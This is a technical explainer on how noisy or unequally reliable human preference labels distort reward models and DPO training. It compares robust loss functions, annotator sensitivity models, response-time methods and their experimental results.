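$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(d+U)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

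So the reward difference is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$, which is 0.85 for $v=1$ and 0.62 for $v=4$. With $v=4$, a true preference of 60% becomes 56%, as it does with a flip rate of 0.2. But a true preference of 90% only drops to 80%, compared with 74% under flips. Flips lower it more because annotators are as likely to click the wrong button in an obvious case as in a close one, but they rarely misjudge an obvious case.

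The shrinkage is nearly the same for all differences of ordinary size, but the formula overstates it for very large ones. With $v=1$, a difference of 5 shrinks to 4.5, while the formula gives 4.2.

The choices alone don't determine the size of this noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each annotator adds a personal error to each response's true reward and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale $s$, the first response wins with probability $\sigma\big((r_1-r_2)/s\big)$. Doubling both the rewards and the errors leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the data determine only the ratio of reward differences to $s$. Economists who study discrete choices, such as whether people drive or take the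 bus, have the same problem and fix the scale of the noise by convention.

Labeling accuracy also depends only on the ratio of the spread in reward differences to the annotators' noise. If the reward differences in a dataset are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model pick the better response about 67% of the time. Doubling the spread or halving the noise raises this to 78%. A dataset with few disagreements may therefore come from careful annotators or from responses that differ a lot in reward.

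With a constant flip rate, by contrast, the recorded preference levels off at $1-\varepsilon$ as the reward difference grows. An analyst can estimate $\varepsilon$ from this ceiling if the reward model is restricted enough, for example to a weighted sum of a few features. If the model can assign any reward difference to each pair, a recorded preference of 74% fits a true preference of 74% with no flips just as well as a true preference of 90% with a flip rate of 0.2. The analyst then needs to estimate $\varepsilon$ separately, from repeated pairs or pairs with an obvious answer.

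### What shrinkage does to the policy

The best policy reweights the starting policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so shrinking every reward difference by the same factor has the same effect as raising $\beta$. If the factor is 0.62, multiplying $\beta$ by 0.62 cancels the shrinkage. The developer does not need to know the factor, because they can try several values of $\beta$ and keep the one that produces the best responses. Normally distributed noise in the perceived difference is therefore fairly harmless, provided it is equally large for all comparisons.

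When labels are randomly flipped, no single $\beta$ restores the correct odds for every pair. Take two pairs whose responses are equally likely under the starting policy, one with a true preference of 90% and the other with 60%. With $\beta = 0.5$, correct rewards would give odds of 81 to 1 for the first pair and 2.25 to 1 for the second. A flip rate of 0.2 reduces these to 8.1 to 1 and 1.6 to 1. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.24 restores the first pair to 81 to 1 but raises the second too high, to 2.8 to 1. Lowering it to 0.30 instead corrects the second pair but leaves the first at only 34 to 1. At any $\beta$, the policy gives too much weight to small differences relative to large ones.

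How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model generates $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so only the ranking matters. Sun and colleagues argue that ranking responses correctly is enough for this kind of optimization. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, extend the argument to training with a KL penalty. They prove that if a reward ranks all responses correctly, the resulting policy earns a higher true reward on average than the starting policy. This guarantee is weak, because a policy can improve on its starting point and still be far from the best one available.

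### Label smoothing

Several corrections change the loss function. In the losses below, $d$ is the model's reward for the recorded winner minus its reward for the recorded loser, and $L(d) = -\log\sigma(d)$ is the ordinary loss. In DPO, $d$ is the difference in implicit rewards, so these losses work for both reward models and DPO.

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It applies label smoothing, a standard technique for training classifiers, and treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

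$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(d) + \varepsilon\,L(-d).$$

This loss includes the flip rate, but it applies the flips a second time instead of undoing them. If the first response wins a share $q$ of the recorded comparisons, the loss is lowest when the model's preference equals $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)q$, which is the flip formula applied to data that already contain flips. A true preference of 90% becomes 74% in the data and then 64% in the model, and the reward difference falls from 2.20 to 1.05 to 0.59.

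Smoothing helps by limiting memorization. Most pairs have only one label, and a large model can keep lowering the ordinary loss on a pair by increasing the reward difference, even when the label is wrong. With smoothing, the loss for a single label is lowest at a difference of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ and increases beyond that point.

### An unbiased loss

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a loss that equals the clean loss on average, even though the labels contain flips. Their solution, robust DPO, subtracts the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it:

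$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(d) - \varepsilon\,L(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To check this, let $d$ be the difference between the truly preferred response and the other one. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is correct and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)L(d) - \varepsilon L(-d)$. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label is flipped and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)L(-d) - \varepsilon L(d)$. When we average over the two cases, the $L(-d)$ terms cancel and $L(d)$ has a weight of $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$. Dividing by the denominator leaves $L(d)$.

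The price is more variance. Since $L(d) - L(-d) = -d$, the variance that flips add to a pair's loss works out to

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,d^2,$$

which is $0.44\,d^2$ at a flip rate of 0.2 and $6\,d^2$ at 0.4. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as ordinary DPO on clean data. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2, and 25 times as many at 0.4.

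Robust DPO also makes memorization worse. For a single label, the subtracted term keeps growing as $d$ increases, so the loss falls without bound. With many labels per pair, the loss on the flipped labels rises with $d$ and prevents this, but most preference datasets have one label per pair.

### Maximum likelihood with a flip rate

Economists had solved a more general version of the problem in the 1990s. In *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting* (1998), Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton studied surveys in which some answers end up in the wrong category. Hausman and colleagues showed that misclassification makes the usual logit and probit estimates inconsistent, meaning that they settle on wrong values however much data there is, and proposed a modified maximum likelihood estimator. The idea is to put the errors into the model: predict the probability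 of the *recorded* answer, and choose the parameters that make the records most probable. For preference data with a constant flip rate, the loss is

$$-\log\big[\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d)\big].$$

It is lowest where $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(d) = q$, so the fitted preference is

$$\sigma(d) = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

For $q = 0.74$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this gives $0.54/0.6 = 0.90$, the true preference.

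If the flip rate is correct, maximum likelihood recovers the true preference, and in large samples no other standard estimator has a lower variance. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also considered this loss but rejected it because its average differs from that of the clean loss. Its minimum is then still in the right place, despite the different average.

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues arrive at the same loss by another route. They first work out how to convert a reward difference $\tilde d$ learned from noisy labels into the clean one:

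$$d = \log\frac{e^{\tilde d} - a}{1 - a\,e^{\tilde d}}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $a$ is 0.25 and a noisy difference of 1.05 becomes 2.20. This formula corrects differences between pairs, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, so Wang and colleagues build the correction into the training loss:

$$-\log\frac{e^{d}+a}{e^{d}+1}.$$

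Multiplying the fraction by $1-\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(d)$, so the new loss differs from the misclassification likelihood only by a constant, which does not affect training.

The novelty is mainly the application to language models, including a practical fix. The steepest slope of this loss is $(1-\sqrt a)/(1+\sqrt a)$, which is 0.33 at an assumed flip rate of 0.2 and 0.10 at 0.4, compared with 1 for the ordinary loss. Training would be much slower at the old learning rate, so Wang and colleagues also test a version that rescales the loss to a maximum slope of 1.

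### Symmetric losses

All of these corrections need a flip rate. Nishimori and colleagues avoid that by using a symmetric loss, one for which $\ell(d) + \ell(-d)$ is a constant $K$. An example is the sigmoid loss, $\ell(d) = \sigma(-d)$, which has $K = 1$. With flips, the average loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-d) = \varepsilon K + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(d).$$

The flips add a constant and rescale the rest, so the same model minimizes the loss with or without them, whatever the flip rate.

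But symmetric losses cannot recover the size of a reward difference $d$. If the first response wins a share $q$ of the comparisons, the average sigmoid loss is $q - (2q-1)\sigma(d)$. This keeps falling as $d$ grows whenever $q$ is above 50%, so minimizing the loss pushes $d$ toward infinity for a 56% preference as well as a 99% one. Limited training and shared parameters keep the differences finite, but their sizes no longer have a clear meaning. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses preserve only the order of the rewards.

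They also prove that randomizing the positions of the two responses turns one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who errs more often when the better response is on the right, into ordinary flips at the average rate. This works because swapping the responses also reverses the label. Randomizing positions does not help with their example of an annotator who favors GPT-4's responses over an older model's, because the annotator favors the same responses in either position. Suppose this annotator never errs when GPT-4 wrote the better response and errs half the time when it wrote the worse one. If GPT-4's response is better in 40% of comparisons, it wins $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6$, or 70%, of the recorded ones, and no loss function can detect this bias from the labels alone.

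The table compares how strongly one label pushes the model towards the recorded winner under each loss, assuming a flip rate of 0.2. The columns give the probability the model currently assigns to that winner.

| Loss | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Robust | 1.23 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
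| Sigmoid | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The ordinary and robust losses have the largest gradients on labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions, although these labels are the most likely to be wrong. Maximum likelihood and the sigmoid loss give them little weight. This protects against flipped labels, but a model that starts out confidently wrong will also be slow to learn from correct ones.

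### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on long or confusing responses, which a constant flip rate ignores. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) keeps the maximum likelihood loss but replaces the constant $\varepsilon$ with a predicted flip rate for each pair. Its method, FA-DPO (for "flipping-aware"), predicts this rate by logistic regression from six features: the average and the absolute difference, within the pair, of the responses' lengths, log-likelihoods and implicit rewards. Training first fits the flip predictor, using what the language model has already learned, and then alternates between updating the predictor and the language model. If the predicted flip rate for a pair exceeds 0.5, training on that pair pushes the model towards the recorded *loser*.

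Flips are hard to tell apart from real preferences. If annotators genuinely prefer the shorter response on some prompts, a predictor that uses length could classify those labels as flips and reverse them. Xu and colleagues' proofs do not rule this out. They show that the language model learns the right preferences given correct flip rates, and that the predictor learns the right flip rates given a correct language model, but neither is correct at the start of training.

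Social scientists have used a similar model for labels from automated classifiers. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) fits a logistic model of the true label together with a model of the classifier's errors, which may depend on the same variables. One example is a classifier that labels comments as toxic.

People may also flip labels deliberately. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, point out that existing robust methods mainly address random noise, whereas an attacker can choose the flips that do the most damage.

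### What the experiments found

Most experiments start with a preference dataset, reverse some of the labels, and measure how well each method performs. The table shows results with 40% of labels reversed. The first row gives the average score, out of 1, from a sentiment classifier. The other rows give the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, as judged by another AI model.

| Study and data | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Newer method |
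|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, film reviews | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | – |
| Nishimori and colleagues, dialogue | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 82.1 (sigmoid loss) |
| Xu and colleagues, mixed prompts | 56.1 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 68.5 (FA-DPO) |
| Wang and colleagues, dialogue | 69.8 | 70.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 (2026 loss) |
| Wang and colleagues, summaries | 56.1 | 57.0 | 77.3 | 77.2 (2026 loss) |

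Conservative DPO barely helps in any of these experiments and does worse than ordinary DPO on the film reviews, as one would expect from a method that adds to the shrinkage.

Robust DPO has mixed results. The 2024 film-review experiment suited it well. The researchers used GPT-2 Large to write positive reviews, defined the true reward with a sentiment classifier, discarded pairs with nearly equal scores, and flipped labels in the remaining pairs at a constant rate. Robust DPO scored as well as DPO trained on clean data. On real dialogue data with an unknown flip rate, they tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO then improved the starting model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

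Nishimori and colleagues, however, gave robust DPO the true flip rate and found almost no benefit. They used 20,000 training pairs, one pass over the data, and ten random seeds for generating the test responses. One reason may be that the flips did little harm, since ordinary DPO only fell from 84.5% without added flips to 79.6% with them. Tuning may also matter, since they fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for every method, while Wang and colleagues tuned each method and found a large benefit from robust DPO on dialogue data from the same source.

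Xu and colleagues reversed every pair for which a randomly initialized logistic model of the features gave a flip probability above 0.8, rather than flipping labels at a constant rate. The flips therefore followed a pattern similar to the one FA-DPO is designed to detect, which probably explains why more flips did not reduce its accuracy. With a smaller model, Pythia-1B, FA-DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs was 69.8% with 20% of labels reversed and 70.8% with 40%, while ordinary DPO fell from 58.6% to 51.9%. If a method can identify the wrong labels, it can reverse them and lose nothing. The researchers did make the test harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features. On the original labels, FA-DPO was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO, but its win rate was no better (66.9% against 67.0%).

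The 2026 loss improved on ordinary DPO in every test that Wang and colleagues ran, using one model with 1.7 billion parameters, one with 3 billion and two with 8 billion. On average across both datasets and added flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%, the 3-billion-parameter model won 85.9% of comparisons with the new loss, 84.7% with robust DPO and 71.4% with ordinary DPO. The 1.7-billion-parameter model won 79.4%, 74.5% and 65.9%, respectively.

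Shrinkage cannot fully explain these gains. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models by best-of-20 sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. The new loss raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average win rate from 75.5% to 79.4%, so it must have improved that order, most likely by reducing memorization of wrong labels.

An experiment by Nishimori and colleagues also suggests memorization. They trained a small network to predict which of two handwritten digits is larger, with 100 passes over 10,000 labeled pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.3% under the ordinary loss, but only from 91.2% to 68.8% under the sigmoid loss. With unlimited data, flips at a constant rate would not change the learned order of the digits under either loss.

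Randomly flipped labels shrink reward differences unevenly, which more data will not fix. They also give the model wrong labels to memorize, a problem that more data or fewer training passes over the data will reduce. The method that performs best in these experiments may reduce memorization more than other methods without correcting the uneven shrinkage.

### Assuming the wrong flip rate

Developers rarely know the flip rate precisely. Suppose the true preference is 90% and the true flip rate is 0.2, so the recorded preference is 74%. The table shows the preference that maximum likelihood would recover under different assumed flip rates, and the odds the policy would give the better response with $\beta = 0.5$ if both responses start out equally likely.

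| Assumed flip rate | Recovered preference | Reward difference | Policy odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 1.05 | 8 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 80% | 1.39 | 16 to 1 |
| 0.20 | 90% | 2.20 | 81 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 3.89 | 2,401 to 1 |
| 0.26 or more | 100% | unlimited | unlimited |

Assuming too low a flip rate corrects only part of the shrinkage, but assuming too high a rate is more dangerous. An excess of only 0.05 multiplies the odds by 30, and a slightly larger one leaves the estimated reward difference unbounded. An error of this size is easy to make. In the chatbot comparisons described earlier, for example, 75 repeats narrowed the flip rate only to between 0.12 and 0.31.

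Wang and colleagues claim the opposite, that assuming too high a flip rate is safe. Their proof relies on the stated assumption that the true preference for the better response is always 100%. In that case the correct reward difference is infinite, so overcorrecting cannot make it larger. They also use this result to recommend a single high rate when flip rates vary between pairs. The advice makes sense if only the order of responses matters. But if annotators' true preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards, assuming too high a rate exaggerates the reward differences, and a policy trained with a KL penalty will move too far from its reference policy.

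A developer can also easily overestimate the flip rate by accident. In the earlier example of a near-tie, annotators prefer the better response 85% of the time and never flip a label, but the agreement formula gives a flip rate of 0.15. Correcting the 85% preference with this rate gives $(0.85-0.15)/0.70$, or 100%. The developer has counted the same disagreement twice, once as a near-tie and once as error, and the correction turns a moderate preference into an unlimited one. Estimating the flip rate from pairs with an obvious answer avoids this. When the estimate is uncertain, a value near the bottom of the plausible range is safer.

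## Comparisons that are unequally noisy

An annotator can spot a broken table at a glance but may need an hour to find a wrong citation. Noise that is stronger for some comparisons than for others can change which response the reward model ranks first, in addition to shrinking the learned rewards.

### A ranking that goes wrong when every majority is right

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with an idea from economics called rational inattention, in which people weigh the value of information against the effort of getting it. Let $d$ be the true reward difference, meaning the one annotators would report if they had taken in everything relevant, and let $q$ be the probability that they pick the first response. Then

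$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = c + \alpha d.$$

The *sensitivity* $\alpha$ measures how strongly the true difference affects the choice. The *default* $c$ is a bias towards one response for reasons unrelated to true reward, such as its position on the screen. Both can vary from pair to pair. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case with $c = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ for every pair. The theory implies this equation exactly only under special conditions, so Xing treats it as an approximation.

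Suppose three responses A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. B and C share a layout, so C's mistake stands out next to B. A solves the problem differently, so comparing it with B or C takes more work. For some small positive $u$, let the log-odds in favor of the better response be $u$ for A against B, $u$ for A against C, and $5u$ for B against C. The sensitivities are then $u$, $u/2$ and $5u$. A majority picks the better response in all three pairs.

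What does the Bradley–Terry fit do with these data? Near zero the logistic curve is almost a straight line, $\sigma(t) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{t}{4}$, so for small log-odds the fit is nearly a least-squares fit to the log-odds themselves. Fix C's reward at 0 and write $x$ and $y$ for the rewards of A and B. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the fit minimizes

$$(x - y - u)^2 + (x - u)^2 + (y - 5u)^2.$$

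Setting the derivatives with respect to $x$ and $y$ to zero gives

$$2x - y = 2u, \qquad 2y - x = 4u.$$

The first equation gives $y = 2x - 2u$. Putting this into the second gives $3x = 8u$, so $x = \tfrac{8}{3}u$ and $y = \tfrac{10}{3}u$. The fit ranks B above A, although A is better and annotators who compare the two prefer A.

The comparisons with C cause the reversal. Annotators who compare A and B directly put A ahead by $u$. But B beats C by $5u$ and A beats C by only $u$, which indirectly puts B ahead of A by $4u$. The indirect estimate combines two comparisons, so it gets half the weight of the direct one, and A's weighted average lead is $\tfrac23 u - \tfrac13 \cdot 4u = -\tfrac23 u$.

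The same thing happens when the log-odds are not small. The table uses $u = 0.4$ and the exact Bradley–Terry fit, which gives rewards of 0.98 to A and 1.11 to B.

| Pair | True difference | Sensitivity | Annotators prefer the better response | Fitted model prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

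Collecting more labels in the same proportions leaves the ranking wrong, but changing the mix of pairs can correct it. In the least-squares approximation, A comes out ahead if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. The learned ranking therefore depends partly on which pairs the developer collected.

### Qualities that are hard to check

When annotators struggle to notice a difference between two responses, their votes split close to 50–50, and a reward model trained on those votes scores the responses almost equally. Suppose a unit of accuracy and a unit of formatting are equally valuable, but annotators have a sensitivity of 0.2 to accuracy and 1 to formatting. If the two contributions add in the log-odds, the reward model learns that a unit of accuracy is worth a fifth of a unit of formatting.

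With $\beta = 0.5$ and correct rewards, one extra unit of either quality would multiply a response's odds by 7.4. With the learned rewards, an extra unit of formatting still multiplies the odds by 7.4, but an extra unit of accuracy multiplies them by only 1.5. As with flipped labels, no single $\beta$ corrects both. In the policy, one extra unit of formatting also outweighs a loss of up to five units of accuracy. The bias therefore favors qualities that are easy to see over those that are hard to check. Xing points out that this is worst for problems such as subtly misleading answers, where the difference matters a great deal and takes effort to find.

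The data in this example fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly. A default that works like a score, such as a general liking for familiar formats, is also consistent with the model. Fitting the model adds this default to the reward as if it were quality, and good agreement between the model and the labels does not reveal the error.

### A small difference or an unnoticed large one

A true difference of $d = 0.2$ with a sensitivity of $\alpha = 1$ gives log-odds of 0.2, and so does $d = 2$ with $\alpha = 0.1$. In both cases annotators prefer the better response 55% of the time. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of that 55% but does not separate $\alpha$ from $d$, because the labels depend only on the product $\alpha d$. Asking the same people again doesn't help either, since they disagree with themselves equally often in the two cases.

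Xing proves that, even without defaults, any rewards that agree with the direction of every majority can reproduce the data exactly, given suitable sensitivities. In the three-response example, any rewards that rank A above B above C can fit, however they are spaced. If defaults can also vary freely, every set of rewards fits, including one that puts C first. A larger reward model cannot solve this problem. In the previous section, the unknown noise scale affected all rewards equally, so the developer could absorb it into $\beta$, but here each pair has its own noise scale.

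Even when a developer knows the sensitivity, a comparison with low sensitivity needs many more labels. When the true difference $d$ is 1, identifying the better of two responses with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels at a sensitivity $\alpha$ of 1 and at least 325 at a sensitivity of 0.1. The number grows with $1/(\alpha d)^2$. Developers who send evenly split pairs back for more labels, because those pairs are the most informative under the Bradley–Terry model, may be choosing the pairs whose labels reveal least.

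### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Some unequal noise can be detected from the log-odds. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds must add up to zero around any loop of comparisons, because $(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$. In the three-response example, they add up to $u + 5u - u = 5u$. Xing proves that a single set of rewards can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if every loop adds up to zero.

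Xing ran this test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, the data contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The share of the squared log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce was 4.2%. Sampling noise alone also creates loops whose log-odds don't sum to zero, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. The share averaged 2.5% in these datasets and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them ($p = 0.008$).

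The result is statistically fairly solid but small, compared with a share of 31% in the three-response example. Counting ties as half a win for each side raises $p$ to 0.06. Causes other than attention could also explain the result. The votes combine many prompts and voters, and if one model is better at code and another at poetry, averaging over different mixes of prompts can create loops even when nobody overlooks anything. The website also chose which pairs to show. A result of zero would not have shown that the votes were unbiased, since the reward model that undervalues accuracy in the last example passes this test.

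### Differences between annotators

Measuring sensitivity directly requires comparisons whose true difference is known. Xing used an older perception experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true differences were known exactly. The participants' fitted sensitivities ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. At a difference of one step, the least sensitive participant would be right 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%.

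The figure comes from judging angles, which differs from judging essays, and it reflects effort and eyesight as well as attention. But the spread between annotators still matters when developers assign work. If careful annotators label one kind of pair and careless annotators label another, the second kind gets noisier labels, and that distorts rankings. Assigning pairs to annotators at random largely prevents this. In the conjoint surveys described earlier, reliability depended on the respondent and hardly at all on the profiles, so random assignment would fix most of the problem there. It doesn't help with flaws that everyone finds hard to see.

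For those, a developer needs either more information or an assumption about how annotators behave, and a wrong assumption can distort the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this problem for rewards learned from demonstrations, in which people perform a task instead of comparing outputs. They prove that a tiny error in the assumed model of human behavior can produce an arbitrarily large error in the reward. Their construction is contrived, however, because the person deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset. If the likelihood has a single, well-defined peak as the reward varies, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Low sensitivity flattens the peak, which loosens this bound.

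### Response times

Annotation software can record how long each choice takes, and people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model. Evidence accumulates with random fluctuations and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward difference $d$. The person chooses when the total reaches $+a$ or $-a$, and a more cautious person has a larger $a$. Let $Y$ be $+1$ if the person picks the first response and $-1$ otherwise, and let $T$ be the decision time. The model implies

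$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \tanh(ad), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ad)}{d}, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{d}{a}.$$

If $a$ is the same for every choice, the average choice divided by the average time gives the reward difference up to a common scale.

Most datasets have one label per pair, so the developer has to predict the average time with another model, whose errors then contaminate the reward. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss that resists this. With a predicted time $t$, a rough first estimate $d_0$ from the labels alone, and the new estimate $\hat d$, they minimize the average of

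$$\big(Y - (T - t)\,d_0 - \hat d\, t\big)^2.$$

When $d_0$ and $\hat d$ are both correct, the terms with $t$ cancel, so small errors in the predicted time hardly matter. The gain over labels is largest for big reward differences, where everyone picks the same response and another label adds almost no information. In experiments with synthetic data and with images from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, the new loss recovered rewards more accurately than a loss that used labels alone. But Sawarni and colleagues generated the choices and times for the images from the drift-diffusion model, so the experiments don't test whether real annotators follow it.

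The assumption of a common $a$ is the weak point. Suppose annotators take care ($a = 1$) over a pair with a true difference of 0.1, and rush ($a = 0.1$) through a pair with a true difference of 1. They pick the better response 55% of the time in both cases. The rushed choices take about a hundredth as long, so an analyst who allowed $a$ to vary could tell the two cases apart, but one who assumed $a = 1$ would estimate the second difference at 10 instead of 1.

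Hard-to-find flaws are a worse problem. If annotators take their time but evidence of the flaw accumulates slowly, both their choices and their response times look like those for a near-tie. Xing recommends using response times to tell such flaws from near-ties, because in the tilted-bar experiment the average time fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. A single response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while a single label carried almost none. But the experiment had no large differences that people overlooked, so it does not show that response times would reveal one.

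Evidence from real choices is mixed. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a small language model to predict a person's choices from a few of that person's earlier choices. The data came from 42 people choosing between foods. With 16 examples, adding response times raised accuracy on people who were not in the training data from 63.1% to 70.5%. They also argue that adapting to new people from labels alone is "fundamentally impossible", but their proof covers only one simplified architecture, which decodes the labels with a fixed linear map. Under the paper's assumptions, a logistic regression on enough of a new person's labels would recover their preferences.

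*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less about timing. It compares response times only within each annotator, so slow readers do not look indecisive, and it uses only the order of those times. The loss trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to an annotator's faster choices. With simulated times, the method needed 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. On MultiPref, a dataset of real judgments of chatbot responses by 227 crowdworkers, response times did not help. The crowdworkers also had to rate each response on several qualities and justify their choice, and the time this took may have obscured how long they spent deciding.

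Replacing response time with agreement among four annotators worked better, raising accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. However, agreement is another summary of the labels, and a flaw that some annotators miss lowers it just as a near-tie does. Using agreement can therefore make a reward model more accurate overall without helping it distinguish missed flaws from near-ties.

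### Two quality thresholds

Another option is to ask about responses one at a time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that the perceived quality of a response is normally distributed with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, both of which vary between responses. The first response then wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

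so a large $s$ acts like low sensitivity. As with the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons leave the overall level and scale undetermined, which does not affect rankings. The more serious difficulty is that most responses appear in only one or a few pairs, and a single win rate cannot determine two means and two standard deviations.

Two yes-or-no questions about each response provide what is missing. Suppose raters say whether a response is at least acceptable (threshold $\tau_1$) and whether it is good (threshold $\tau_2$). Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the two shares of yes answers. Then

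$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of raters call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, which gives $r = 1$ and $s = 1$. If only 69% call another response acceptable and 50% call it good, then $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $r$ is still 1 but $s$ is 2. The two responses are equally good on average, but raters are less sure about the second.

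The thresholds helped on most measures. Reward models trained on MultiPref scored 71.7% on RewardBench with the Bradley–Terry loss, 73.2% with means and standard deviations but no thresholds, and 78.4–82.1% with thresholds. The models with thresholds also held up better when Fang and colleagues trained policies against them. But among the models trained on MultiPref, thresholds did not improve accuracy on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, where the Bradley–Terry model scored highest at 59.3%.

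Fang and colleagues used an existing reward model or an AI judge, instead of people, to answer the threshold questions. They scored every response and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the information about quality in these scores. Because each response received only one score, the fitted $s$ probably reflects how hard that score was to predict more than how much annotators vary.

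The method also assumes that the same perceived quality determines both the comparisons and the threshold answers, and that this perceived quality is right on average. A rater who overlooks a false claim when comparing two responses would probably also call the one containing it good. One $s$ per response may not be enough either. In the three-response example, the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C need variances in the ratio 1 to 4 to 0.04, which would require B's own variance to be negative.

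### A rationality parameter for each comparison

Robotics researchers often call the sensitivity $\alpha$ a *rationality parameter* and use one value for all the data. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead ask an AI judge how likely it is that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias. An example is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". If the judge gives a probability $D$, the choice gets

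$$\alpha = \sigma\big(30\,(0.4 - D)\big),$$

with constants that the researchers tuned on validation data. This is close to an on-off switch: $\alpha$ is 0.95 at $D = 0.3$ and 0.05 at $D = 0.5$. The reward model then minimizes $-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,[r_w - r_l]\big)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses.

Suppose three annotators pick the biased answer and one picks the correct answer. With $\alpha = 1$ for everyone, the fit puts the biased answer ahead by 1.1. If the judge gives the biased choices $D = 0.5$ and the correct one $D = 0.3$, the fit instead puts the correct answer ahead by about 2.6.

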